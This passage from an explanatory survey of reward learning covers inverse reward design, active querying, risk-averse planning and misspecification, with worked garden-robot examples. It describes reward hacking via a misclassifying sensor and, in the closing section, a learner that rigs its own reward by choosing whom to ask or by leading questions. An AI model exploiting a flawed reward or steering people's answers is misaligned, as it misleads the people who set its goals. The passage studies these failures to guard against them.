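
Alice's training environment has no lava, so the lava count in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever weight she gives lava. Every possible lava weight therefore explains her choice equally well. The robot becomes fairly sure about the grass weight, but its posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior.

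The exact posterior takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to compare Alice's reward function with every other one she could have written and plan a route for each. One shortcut turns the problem back into IRL. The learner works out how the robot would behave in the training environment under the stated reward, then treats that behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations, using a larger $\beta$ the more it trusts the designer.

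### Planning for the worst sampled reward

A posterior over rewards does not make a robot cautious by itself. If the robot maximises its expected reward, it acts exactly as it would if the average reward were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw sample weights $w_i$ from the posterior and choose the trajectory $\xi$ with the best worst case. They tried two versions:

$$\max_{\xi}\, \min_i\, w_i^\top \phi(\xi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\xi} \sum_{s \in \xi} \min_i\, w_i^\top \phi(s)$$

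The first version of worst-case planning scores the whole trajectory under its single worst reward sample, while the second picks the worst sample separately for each step. Suppose a path crosses one red tile and one blue tile. Under one sample, red is worth −10 and blue is worth 8, and under the other, the values are swapped. The first version scores the path −2, since the total is the same under either sample, but the second scores it −20 because it counts each tile as −10. If a detour is worth −5, the robot crosses the tiles under the first version and takes the detour under the second.

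The second version is too pessimistic in theory, since the true reward does not change from step to step, but it was much more robust in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because they had few samples. The first version needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once, whereas the second needs only one pessimistic sample for each kind.

Worst-case planning also needs a zero point for each sampled reward. Suppose action *a* scores 1 higher than *b* under one sample and 2 lower under another. If *a* is set to zero under both samples, *b*'s worst case is −1, so the robot picks *a*. If *b* is set to zero instead, *a*'s worst case is −2, so the robot picks *b*. With two actions, the robot picks the reference action unless the other is better under every sample.

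Using the starting state as the reference makes an unsure robot stay where it is. Using the average behaviour from training makes it behave roughly that way instead. This second reference worked best in the tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

In the main experiments, robots trained on maps of dirt and grass and were then tested on maps with 5% lava. The IRD robot entered lava less often than one that maximised the stated reward. It also coped with a form of reward hacking, in which a robot exploits a flaw in the stated reward. Two sensors gave matching readings during training, but in the test one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The IRD robot drove to a target that both sensors classified correctly.

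In a harder test, the robot received 50 raw measurements per cell and no feature for lava. IRD still helped, but it performed worse when Alice defined her reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could misclassify lava as the target.

The experiments measured only how many runs entered lava. A robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score, so the results do not show how much the caution reduced task performance.

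Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, develop a similar idea without a posterior. They assume that the stated reward has a correlation of $r$ with the true one in the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. Their learner then maximises its return under the worst reward that fits this assumption. For a policy that stays within those situations, they prove that

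$$\text{true improvement} \ge r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

Here $g$ is the policy's gain in stated reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, and $\chi^2$ measures how much its pattern of visits differs from the reference policy's. With $r = 0.6$, a gain of 1 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.6 if $\chi^2$ is 1. If the same gain requires a $\chi^2$ of 2, the bound drops to −0.2 and improvement is no longer guaranteed. The true reward could be arbitrarily bad outside the familiar situations, as with the lava.

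Liu and colleagues report that, across five test environments, their learner achieves better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy. Their learner never asks anyone whether unfamiliar situations are harmless.

### Asking the designer to compare rewards

IRD learns from one finished reward function, which may leave important preferences unknown. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a shopping assistant that books flights. Alice adjusts its reward function until it picks the $7 non-stop daytime flight from a training set. She also dislikes overnight flights, but she forgets to penalise them because the assistant never picked one by mistake. When it later chooses from a different set of flights, it books an overnight one.

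Asking Alice for her best reward function again would not help, since she would give the same answer. Active IRD (AIRD) instead restricts her choice to two reward functions, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best one available, but her choice shows how much she dislikes flying at night. If the designer never errs, asking for the best of five reward functions has only five possible outcomes, while pairwise comparisons can reveal which of the 120 possible rankings is correct.

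AIRD chooses each set of candidates for its expected information gain about the true reward, greedily adding one reward function at a time. In a second format, the designer sets the weights of one or a few features, for example with a slider for the overnight penalty, while AIRD fixes the rest.

The learner was tested on choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on navigating a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. It asked up to 20 queries in one training environment, and its regret was then measured in 100 new ones. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small queries led to lower regret than full IRD, although larger queries did better at the start. Choosing the queries by information gain reduced regret further. The greedy search matched a search through 10,000 random queries with much less computation.

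In one experiment, the true reward included interactions between features. AIRD could learn it from questions about simple weighted sums, as long as the learner allowed for interactions. When the learner wrongly assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum, its posterior had low entropy but its regret in new environments was high. Cautious planning would have offered little protection here, because it accounts only for rewards the learner still considers plausible, and the learner was confident in the wrong ones.

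AIRD (Mindermann et al., 2018) does not act cautiously, because it plans with the average reward under the posterior. In its experiments, possible weights range evenly from −9 to 9, so a feature missing from the training environment, such as lava, would have an average weight of about 0. The robot would drive across the lava as if it were harmless. The experiments did not test this case, and they used simulated designers whose reliability the learner knew.

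*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a more recent method that also corrects a stated reward by asking a person. The person chooses the better of two behaviours, one from the policy that the current reward produces and one from a reference policy, and the learner adds a correction to the reward. When the stated reward ranked the two wrongly, the method is biased towards lowering the score of the rejected behaviour, because reward hacking usually exploits a score that is too high.

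On simulated reward-hacking tasks, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the learner has to run the flawed policy to produce the comparisons, which is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous on a road.

### Caution while the answers arrive

Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design (RBAIRD) combines AIRD's questions with IRD's caution. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, presents it in a single-author preprint, which he wrote with guidance from the Non-Trivial Fellowship. It works in rounds:

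1. The robot acts cautiously under its current posterior and stores the environments it meets until it has a full batch.
2. The learner picks the set of candidate reward functions whose comparison should be most informative across the whole batch.
3. The designer chooses the best candidate separately for each environment, and the learner updates its posterior after each choice.
4. After a fixed number of such queries, the robot carries the posterior over to the next batch.

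The robot samples weights from the posterior and calculates the reward of each state under each sample. It then scores each state either by the lowest of these rewards or by their average minus a multiple of their variance, and uses ordinary planning to find the route with the highest total score.

Liampas tested the method on 12 × 12 grids with simulated answers. For comparison, he ran AIRD with the same way of choosing questions.

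| Set-up | Answers needed to find the true reward |
|---|---|
| AIRD, one environment | Close to optimal behaviour after about 50, never fully certain |
| Batches of 5 environments, 5 queries per batch | 30 |
| Batches of 5 environments, 1 query per batch | 15 |
| Batches of 10 environments, 3 queries per batch | 10 |

In the last row, the learner needed only one query, but the designer had to answer it in ten environments. The saving over AIRD is still large, and it comes from the variety of environments, since caution does not affect these figures.

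The benefit of the cautious planner is less clear. Its routes had lower reward variance under the posterior than those of a planner that maximised average reward. But it collected much less true reward while the posterior was still wide. Its regret fell sharply only when the learner was almost sure of the reward, and by then the other planner was also close to optimal. The robot may stay near its starting point and ignore its goal because the way there is uncertain, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success".

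Variance is a questionable measure of danger. Suppose one route is certain to lose 5, and another is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The second route is better under either reward. But its average is 5 and its variance is 25, so with a variance coefficient of 1 it scores 5 − 25 = −20. The first route scores −5, so the robot takes the certain loss. Under the worst-case rule, the robot would take the second route, because its worst value is 0.

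Liampas averaged regret and variance over his test environments. The averages show that caution lowered typical performance, but not whether it prevented a few very bad runs, which would be the main reason to use it.

He also tested unknown features by holding some at zero in early batches and introducing them gradually over six batches. The cautious robot's variance was almost half that of the other planner while the learner was very unsure, and both planners reached optimal performance after about 40 answers. Each batch had ten answers, so this was around the end of the fourth batch, before the last features appeared. The learner may have been choosing from a finite list of complete reward functions, in which case the weights it already knew could have been enough to identify one function and fill in its remaining weights. If so, adapting to a truly unforeseen feature would be harder than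 it was in this test.

### Trading average return against the worst cases

Worst-case planning lets a single very unlikely sample decide what the robot does. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the whole posterior and let the user decide how much the bad cases should count. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

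Here $\psi$ is a measure of performance, such as the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. Low returns are bad, so CVaR is now the average return in the worst $1-\alpha$ share of cases, and a higher CVaR is better. The learner maximizes only the average return at $\lambda = 1$ and only the CVaR at $\lambda = 0$.

Take the garden robot with a 0.5% chance that the lawn is new. Crossing earns 1 on an established lawn and loses 50 on a new one, and going round earns 0. The average return of crossing is 0.745. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 0.5% with damage and 4.5% without, so the CVaR is

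$$\frac{0.005 \times (-50) + 0.045 \times 1}{0.05} = -4.1$$

The robot crosses if $0.745\lambda - 4.1(1-\lambda)$ is above zero, which requires a $\lambda$ of more than about 0.85.

Optimising a policy for VaR is NP-hard, but with CVaR the problem becomes a linear program. The variables are the policy's visitation frequencies $u(s,a)$, which Regan and Boutilier also use. With $N$ sampled rewards of probability $p_i$, the program is

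$$\max_{u \ge 0,\;\sigma}\;\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^N p_i \psi_i + (1-\lambda)\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^N p_i \max\{0,\, \sigma - \psi_i\}\right)$$

The return under sample $i$ is $\psi_i = \sum_{s,a} u(s,a) R_i(s,a)$. The number $\sigma$ marks where the worst cases begin, and the last sum measures how far returns fall below it. For the robot crossing the lawn, the best $\sigma$ is 1, and the bracketed expression equals $1 - 0.005 \times 51/0.05 = -4.1$, as before.

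The frequencies must also describe a possible policy. For every state $s'$, the visits have to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

$$\sum_a u(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s' \mid s,a)\, u(s,a)$$

The probability of each action in a state is that action's frequency divided by the total for the state. A laptop solved the program for a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes, not counting the time to sample the posterior.

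In the first test, a factory decides whether to replace the parts of ageing machines. Replacement is expensive. Waiting costs little on average but carries a small chance of a very high cost, which grows with age. With $\lambda = 1$ the policy never replaces anything, and with $\lambda = 0$ it always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in the middle-aged ones. With intermediate values, the average return is slightly lower, but the results in the worst 1% of cases are much better.

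The policy replaces some parts at random, so the improvement holds only on average, and a machine it skips may still break down.

The second test was a grid of white and red cells with one demonstration, which stayed on white cells. With $\lambda = 0$, BROIL took a shortcut through a red cell. Some plausible rewards also penalize white cells, so a long path over them is risky too.

A second version measures the policy's return minus the demonstrator's. A reward that penalizes white cells also lowers the demonstrator's return, so it counts less against a policy that stays on white. At $\lambda = 0$ this version's policy avoided red entirely, and it used the short cut more as $\lambda$ increased. Two learners with the same posterior, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ can therefore take opposite routes if they measure performance differently.

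BROIL had a better average and a better CVaR than a worst-case method and a method that ignores risk. But Brown and colleagues evaluated all the policies on the posterior that BROIL had optimised for, so the comparison shows that the optimisation works but not how the policies would perform if the posterior were wrong. They acknowledge that BROIL does not guarantee safety. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the objective to tasks with continuous states and unknown dynamics.

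### When caution can replace a question

If there is a 6% chance that the lawn is new, the 0.95-VaR of the garden robot's regret from crossing it is 50. This is above the stopping threshold of 2, so the robot has to ask before crossing. If it goes round instead, its regret is at most 1 and it doesn't need to ask. An answer would still be worth 0.94 on average, but that would not justify asking if the interruption were worse than that for the owner.

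Now suppose the robot finds a shelf of unfamiliar potted plants. Watering them earns a reward of 30 if they are thirsty, but -30 if they are cacti, because they would rot. The robot considers both equally likely, and not watering earns 0 either way.

| Cautious action | Return under either reward | Variance of return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go round the lawn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave the pots dry | 0 | 0 | 30 |

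A robot that measures risk by its return cannot tell these cases apart. With the worst-case planner, the variance penalty or the return version of BROIL at $\lambda = 0$, it would leave the pots dry and rate that as perfectly safe. If it used the same measure to decide whether to ask, it would not ask, and the plants would die. It would also learn nothing by leaving them alone, so it would do the same with the next shelf.

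The 0.95-VaR of regret is 30 whether the robot waters the pots or leaves them dry, so neither action is cautious by this measure and the robot has to ask. A correct answer would be worth 15 on average. Using regret also avoids having to choose a zero point, because regret compares each action with the best one under the same reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this limitation in 2017. Their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava if it had seen neither before, and they expected follow-up questions to the designer to fix this. A learner can combine caution with questions by using the regret of its cautious policy to decide whether to ask, and acting cautiously until it gets an answer.

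Sometimes the robot can also check for itself, for example by reading the label on a pot. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) lists the choice between acting, observing and asking as an open challenge. It suggests weighing how reversible the action is, how bad a mistake would be, and how likely another observation is to resolve the uncertainty.

### When the learner knows no safe action

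Going around the lawn works because the robot knows the path is harmless. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that may not know of a harmless option. In each round, its action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall chance is the product of the chances in each round. Even at 99.9% per round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds is only 37%.

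The learner can ask a mentor what to do. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that a learner could master when mistakes are recoverable, their algorithm asks in a shrinking share of rounds, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a simple rule of this kind, in which the learner acts alone if its current state is close to relevant states it has already asked about, and asks for help otherwise. At the edge of the lava, a robot following this rule would stop and ask Alice, while the IRD robot would look for a route around it.

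## What does asking cost, and when do the safety guarantees fail?

A robot that stops at the edge of the lava to ask Alice avoids a mistake, but it also interrupts her. Every query takes some of the demonstrator's time, and some queries also make the demonstrator wait for a computation or require the robot to enter a dangerous state. A learner can weigh these drawbacks against the value of an answer. Wrong assumptions behind its risk estimate are harder for it to detect, because it calculates the estimate from them.

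### The person's time

Comparing two short videos takes a few seconds, but a person using a wearable robot, such as a powered leg brace, has to walk with each setting before judging it. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, assume two minutes per query for such devices.

Such a device starts without a model of how its control settings will affect this person, for example how much energy walking will take, or of how the person values those effects. Park and Collins therefore learn both models at once. The forward model predicts outcomes from settings, and the inverse model is a posterior over rewards for outcomes. Each round takes only one new trial because the person compares the new setting with the previous one.

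A learner that seeks information gain would pick the setting whose predicted outcomes make the most informative comparison. But if the forward model is wrong, the person ends up comparing outcomes other than the predicted ones. Park and Collins instead look at 32 other settings for which the person's preference is still unclear. They pick the trial that should remove the most uncertainty about those comparisons by improving the forward model, the inverse model or both.

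They tested this on 30 simulated users with eight outcomes each, and counted the queries until the learner mispredicted only 10% of new comparisons:

| How the learner chose queries | Queries needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Information gain | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Park and Collins's method | 413 | 13.8 hours |

The new method saves about 18 hours compared with random queries, but it still takes almost 14 hours of trials, which is a lot to ask of anyone. Much of this time goes to comparisons between outcomes with similar rewards. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the simulated users answered wrongly 24% of the time when two outcomes differed by 0.02, and almost never when they differed by 0.08. When the learner only had to predict comparisons with a difference of at least 0.08, it needed about 50 queries, or less than two hours. Stopping once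 regret falls below a threshold should save time in the same way, because the learner can leave close comparisons unresolved.

Every method needed more queries when the simulation was noisier, but the relative advantage of choosing queries over asking at random also grew. The advantage of information gain shrank as the number of outcomes increased, and with the most outcomes tested it needed more queries than random selection. It also did worse than random selection on the easiest comparisons, where the two outcomes differ most and a wrong choice is worst. A risk-aware criterion might do better on those comparisons, but Park and Collins did not test one. They also have not yet tried their method on people.

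### Waiting for the next question

ActiveVaR can score its queries in about a hundredth of a second, but like information-gain methods, it still has to sample from a new posterior after each answer. Selecting several queries at once reduces this to one round of sampling per batch. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) selects ten comparisons at a time.

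Taking the ten comparisons with the highest information gain would waste questions. If the best query puts the cup in the corner of the table, a query with the cup one centimetre to the left has almost the same information gain, but its answer would add little to what the first answer revealed. Trying every batch to find the best one is impossible in practice, since there are about $2 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose 10 queries from 200.

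Their main method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. In its simplest form, two queries with information gains $q_1$ and $q_2$ and a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1 get the score

$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - s^2)$$

Suppose the two cup queries have gains of 0.47 and 0.46 and a similarity of 0.95, which gives them a score of about 0.005. If the learner instead pairs the first with a question about a bowl, which has a gain of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.1 to the first, the score is about 0.020, so the learner ranks this pair higher. It builds the batch one query at a time, each time adding the query that gives the highest score.

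With batches of ten, the computer needed about 3 seconds per query, so the person waited roughly half a minute and could then answer ten questions in a row. Choosing queries one at a time took 36 to 146 seconds each, depending on the task. The comparison favours batches, because the batch methods picked from a prepared list of 500,000 queries while the older method searched all possible trajectories. Biyik and his co-authors acknowledge this possible bias, but argue that batches would still be faster because the learner samples and scores less often.

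The drawback of asking in batches of ten is that the learner can't use the first nine answers to choose the tenth query. When Biyik and his co-authors varied the batch size in the driving simulator, larger batches took less computing time per query, but the learner needed more queries. Their comparison with choosing one query at a time is harder to interpret, because on two other tasks the one-at-a-time search failed to find good queries, and the learner learned less than with the batch method. They expect a learner choosing one query at a time from the same list as the batch method to learn more per query, but to take too long to be practical.

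ActiveVaR would need a similar correction for variety, since the ten states with the highest VaR are probably close together. Batches also delay its stopping rule, so a learner that could have stopped after three answers will ask all ten questions. But several people with the same preferences can answer a batch in parallel.

### Asking about things that never happened

For a critique query, ActiveVaR runs the robot's current policy from the state where that policy seems most dangerous. In a simulator this is harmless, but on a road it would be reckless. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid the problem by asking about imagined behaviour. Their method, ReQueST, has three stages:

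1. From recorded behaviour, train a model that predicts what happens next and estimates how realistic a trajectory is.
2. Use this model to construct trajectories, ask the person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and train several neural networks to predict the labels. Repeat until the person is satisfied.
3. Let the robot act on the learned reward.

In every round of the second stage, the learner constructs four trajectories: the one on which the networks disagree most, the one least like anything the person has labelled, and the ones with the highest and lowest predicted reward. The high-reward trajectory can reveal bad behaviour that the networks wrongly rate as good, which the robot would go on to exploit. The low-reward one tests whether the networks can detect danger. ReQueST doesn't calculate regret, but its high-reward query resembles ActiveVaR's critique query, because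 both show the person what the robot should do according to its current reward estimate.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a square map with a goal in one corner and a trap in the opposite corner. The robot started near the goal during training and near the trap afterwards. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without entering one, and its robot never fell into the trap. Two learners that could only ask about states they had actually reached never learned about the trap, and their robots failed 75% of the time. The team designed the map to show this difference and averaged the results over only three runs, so we can't infer much about other tasks from the size of the gap.

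The first stage can be dangerous. In these experiments, the recorded behaviour came from random movement, which on a real machine could cause the accidents the method is meant to prevent. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead, and note that one such model can serve many later tasks.

The most informative question is often about a scene the person has never encountered. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem. Suppose that in every scene so far, either one track was empty or the trolley's current track had fewer people than the other. Someone who wants to minimize deaths and someone who refuses to cause a death would then make the same choices. Their choices would differ only in a scene with more people on the current track and at least one on the other, and a question about that scene is also the hardest to answer.

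ReQueST limits how strange a question can be by maximising

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J(\tau)$ is one of the four scores and $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the model. A higher $\lambda$ produces more realistic questions. In a car-racing game the most realistic questions worked best, while on the map with the trap the learner had to ask about unrealistic jumps to find the trap at all. The labels came from a program, so these tests don't measure how often a person would misread a strange scene.

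The batch study gives some evidence of how people interpret such questions. Ten participants answered 150 comparisons in each of two simulators. In the driving simulator, one preferred hitting another car to leaving the road, and a second mistook some collisions for near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. In the other simulator, where a robot tosses an object into one of two baskets, some participants didn't know how to judge a throw that landed between the baskets. A risk-aware learner has reason to ask more about near-collisions than about ordinary driving, so misreadings like the second participant's could affect much of its evidence.

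### A feature the model lacks

Most of the methods above represent the reward as a weighted sum of known features. If the list lacks a feature the person cares about, no candidate reward can depend on it, so the learner does not ask about it.

Suppose the garden robot's list of features includes grass but not freshly sown seed. Every candidate reward then assigns the same value to crossing a new lawn as to crossing an old one. The owner has approved of crossing nine old lawns, so crossing grass is fine under every plausible reward, and the robot's regret for crossing a new lawn is zero. The VaR, CVaR and information gain of a question about the new lawn are all close to zero. A robot that calculates minimax regret from the same features would also conclude that crossing the new lawn is fine.

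An objection might not help either. Suppose the robot happens to ask the owner about a new lawn, and the owner says no. If the robot assumes people answer correctly 88% of the time, it treats the objection as a mistake. Starting from even odds, after nine approvals and one objection it puts the odds that the owner doesn't mind at about nine million to one. It also expects about one wrong answer in ten, so it sees no sign of a problem.

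In Park and Collins's simulations, leaving relevant outcomes out of the feature list sharply increased the learner's errors, while adding irrelevant ones increased them only slightly. They recommend keeping any feature that might plausibly matter but adding measurements only for a good reason, since every extra feature requires some additional queries.

A model can also have the right features but combine them too simply. When the simulated users' rewards were curved, a learner that assumed a weighted sum stopped improving before its error fell to 10%, however well it chose its queries. A Gaussian process kept improving, and its error was between 6.4% and 7.7% after 1,000 queries even when the simulated rewards came from families of functions it had not assumed. Mindermann and colleagues found in 2018 that a learner with too simple a model can be confident and still have high regret in new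 environments.

Both kinds of criterion fail here, but risk-aware selection probably fares worse because it also determines when to stop. Once the VaR is below the threshold, the learner stops querying and reports that its policy is safe. A learner that seeks information about the reward makes no safety claim and may continue querying until some answers no longer fit its reward model.

One known remedy is for the robot to check for answers that fit its candidate rewards badly. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes earlier work in which the robot flags any behavior they can't explain. In the garden, if the person objected to crossing new lawns in ten of 20 answers, that would be far more than the two or three objections that noise would produce. But the robot has to ask about new lawns to get those answers, and its own criterion for choosing questions never leads it to do so. Adding a few random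 questions, or questions about scenes that look new, would make the check more useful.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses a related gap, where the person's teaching has left a feature underspecified. The method finds such features and asks comparison queries about them, so the robot does the work of filling the gap. This should help when "freshly sown" is on the learner's list of features but the learner has only seen old lawns. It is less clear how the method could help when the feature isn't on the list.

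### A wrong model of the person

With unlimited data, a wrong value of $\beta$ does little harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a learner that knows the person's whole policy can have any error in $\beta$ and still rank all policies correctly. If it assumes a $\beta$ twice the true value, it infers a reward half as large, which ranks policies the same way.

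This is less reassuring for a learner that measures risk. If the inferred reward is half its true size, the learner also halves every regret, so it would measure a regret of 2 as 1 and accept it under a threshold of 1.5. Methods that fix the size of the weights avoid this problem, but then the learner can't compensate for a wrong $\beta$ by rescaling the reward.

With only a few answers, a wrong $\beta$ mainly makes the learner too confident or too cautious. In the vase example, the learner assumes $\beta = 1$ and stops when one hypothesis leads by two answers. If $\beta$ is really 0.5, the person picks the better spot only 73% of the time, and the learner stops with the wrong hypothesis in 12% of cases instead of the 1.8% it calculates. It reports a 0.95-VaR of 0 when the correct value is 2. Assuming $\beta = 0.5$ when it is really 1 is much safer, because the learner waits for a lead of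 three answers and is then wrong in only 0.25% of cases.

The remedy is therefore to assume a low $\beta$, or to learn it along with the reward, as Park and Collins do. Information gain relies on $\beta$ more than ActiveVaR does when choosing the next question, because it also has to predict how noisy the answer will be. But a stopping rule based on VaR is more sensitive to $\beta$ than one based on information gain, because a small change in the posterior can move a dangerous reward out of the worst 5%.

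Other errors can do harm even with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one. The reason is that the terms of potential shaping cancel only when both discount factors are the same. If shaping that cancels at $\gamma_1$ meets a discount factor of $\gamma_2$, what remains is

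$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_2^t\, \Phi(s_{t+1})$$

With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, every visit to a state with $\Phi = 1{,}000$ leaves a penalty of 10. Demonstrations can't rule out such a large $\Phi$, because it has no effect on the person's behaviour. A similar theorem covers errors in the transition probabilities.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate note that a narrower set of candidates could exclude the extreme ones, as long as it still contains the true reward. A learner with a short and correct list of features may be much less sensitive to errors than in these worst cases. But a risk-aware learner uses the discount factor and the transition probabilities both to infer the reward and to calculate regret, so errors in them affect it twice.

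A third theorem concerns small errors in the observed policy, and seems less worrying for risk. Two people who barely care where the vase goes might choose the middle 50.1% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Their policies are almost identical, but they rank the two spots in opposite order. Skalse and Abate's measure of distance ignores the size of a reward, so mistaking one person's reward for the other's counts as a large error, even though the regret would be tiny.

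### When more questions make it worse

A person can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose someone wants the vase beside the cup in the corner but puts it in the middle 60% of the time, because the corner is hard to reach. The learner assumes that people pick the better spot 88% of the time. If it stops asking once one hypothesis leads by two answers, it settles on the wrong one 69% of the time. Requiring a lead of three, which is meant to be safer, raises this to 77%.

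A stricter VaR threshold requires more questions, but it can't correct a bias in the answers. The learner interprets every answer with the same model, so the extra answers can make it more certain of the wrong reward. Information gain has the same problem, but a learner that asks about many different situations may be more likely to detect inconsistent answers. ActiveVaR asks mostly about the riskiest states, so if the bias is strongest there, as it was for the participant who mistook collisions for near misses, most of the evidence will be biased.

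The learner can also go wrong by misjudging which options the person has. If the person can't reach the corner, putting the vase in the middle isn't evidence that they prefer it there, but a learner that assumes they could choose either place will treat it as evidence. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues, which found that such mistakes can be catastrophic in some cases.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two ways to reduce such errors: add detail to the model of the person by hand, or learn the model from data. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a learner can't infer both the reward and the person's biases from the same behaviour merely by preferring simple explanations. To learn the model, it needs other information, such as practice tasks in which everyone knows the right answer. If the person often puts a vase in the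 middle after being told to put it in the corner, the learner can measure the bias directly.

### Rewards the sampler misses

Even with a correct model, the learner works from a sample of the posterior, and the sample may contain too few of the rewards under which its policy does badly. Suppose there is a 6% chance that the lawn is new, but the sampler finds such rewards only half as often as it should:

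| Share of samples with a new lawn | Information gain of asking | Average regret of crossing | 0.95-CVaR | 0.95-VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (correct) | 0.33 bits | 3 | 50 | 50 |
| 3% | 0.19 bits | 1.5 | 30 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the share of dangerous samples roughly halves the information gain and the average regret, and lowers the CVaR by 40%, but the VaR falls from 50 to 0. Risk-aware selection by a quantile such as VaR is therefore the most sensitive to an imperfect sampler, and selection by CVaR is less so. If the sampler misses all the dangerous rewards, every criterion fails.

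Chance alone can cause the error in the middle row. With 100 independent samples, the usual estimate of the 0.95-VaR is the 95th smallest regret, which is 50 only if at least six samples have a new lawn. In 44% of cases fewer than six do, and the robot detects no risk. Brown and Niekum's confidence bound reduces the chance of this error. For 95% confidence it uses the 99th smallest regret, so the robot misses the risk only when fewer than two samples have a new lawn, which happens 1.5% of the time.

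The bound gives no protection if the random walk never reaches the dangerous rewards, for example because a wide stretch of implausible rewards lies in between. The standard precaution is to start several walks far apart and check that their results match.

Fast approximations carry a similar risk. Park and Collins fit a Gaussian distribution around the most probable reward and draw 512 samples from it. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it can't represent a separate, less probable group of rewards. The approximation may be good enough for their method, which averages over the samples, but it would be a poor basis for a 0.95-VaR. They did not test what it misses. Regan and Boutilier avoid sampling by searching directly for the plausible reward that gives the current policy its highest regret, but this takes much more computation.

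### Steering the answers

The learner's mistakes so far have been unintentional. But a learner that collects reward while still learning what the reward is can also score higher, by its own measure, if it gets one answer rather than another. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. The child will collect a reward of 10 if told "banker" and 1 if told "doctor", because banking is easier to succeed at.

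| What the parents would say | What the child gains by choosing whom to ask | Name for this case |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree | Nothing, since both would give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each says either with probability one half, independently | Nothing on average, but the choice decides the career when they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows it | The child can pick its own reward | Riggable |

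In the last case, the child asks the mother and learns nothing. More formally, a learning process is unriggable if the reward function that the learner expects to end up with is the same whatever it does:

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid h] \quad \text{is the same for every policy } \pi$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, and the condition must hold from every point in the interaction. Armstrong and colleagues show that a riggable learner may choose actions that are certain to lose reward under every candidate reward function, in order to influence which one it learns.

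Unriggable processes can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays chess as white or black, and its reward is 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it gets 1 if the other side wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program swaps them. An uninfluenceable process prevents this, because the reward depends only on facts the learner can't change.

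The wording of a question can have the same effect. The garden robot could ask "Did you sow this lawn recently?", which the owner always answers correctly. Or it could ask "I can cross as usual, can't I?", to which an owner with a new lawn absent-mindedly says yes half the time. Suppose the robot knows this but, like the child, treats any answer as final:

| Question | Chance that the robot crosses | Reward the robot expects | True average reward |
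|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 94% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Leading | 97% | 0.97 | −0.56 |

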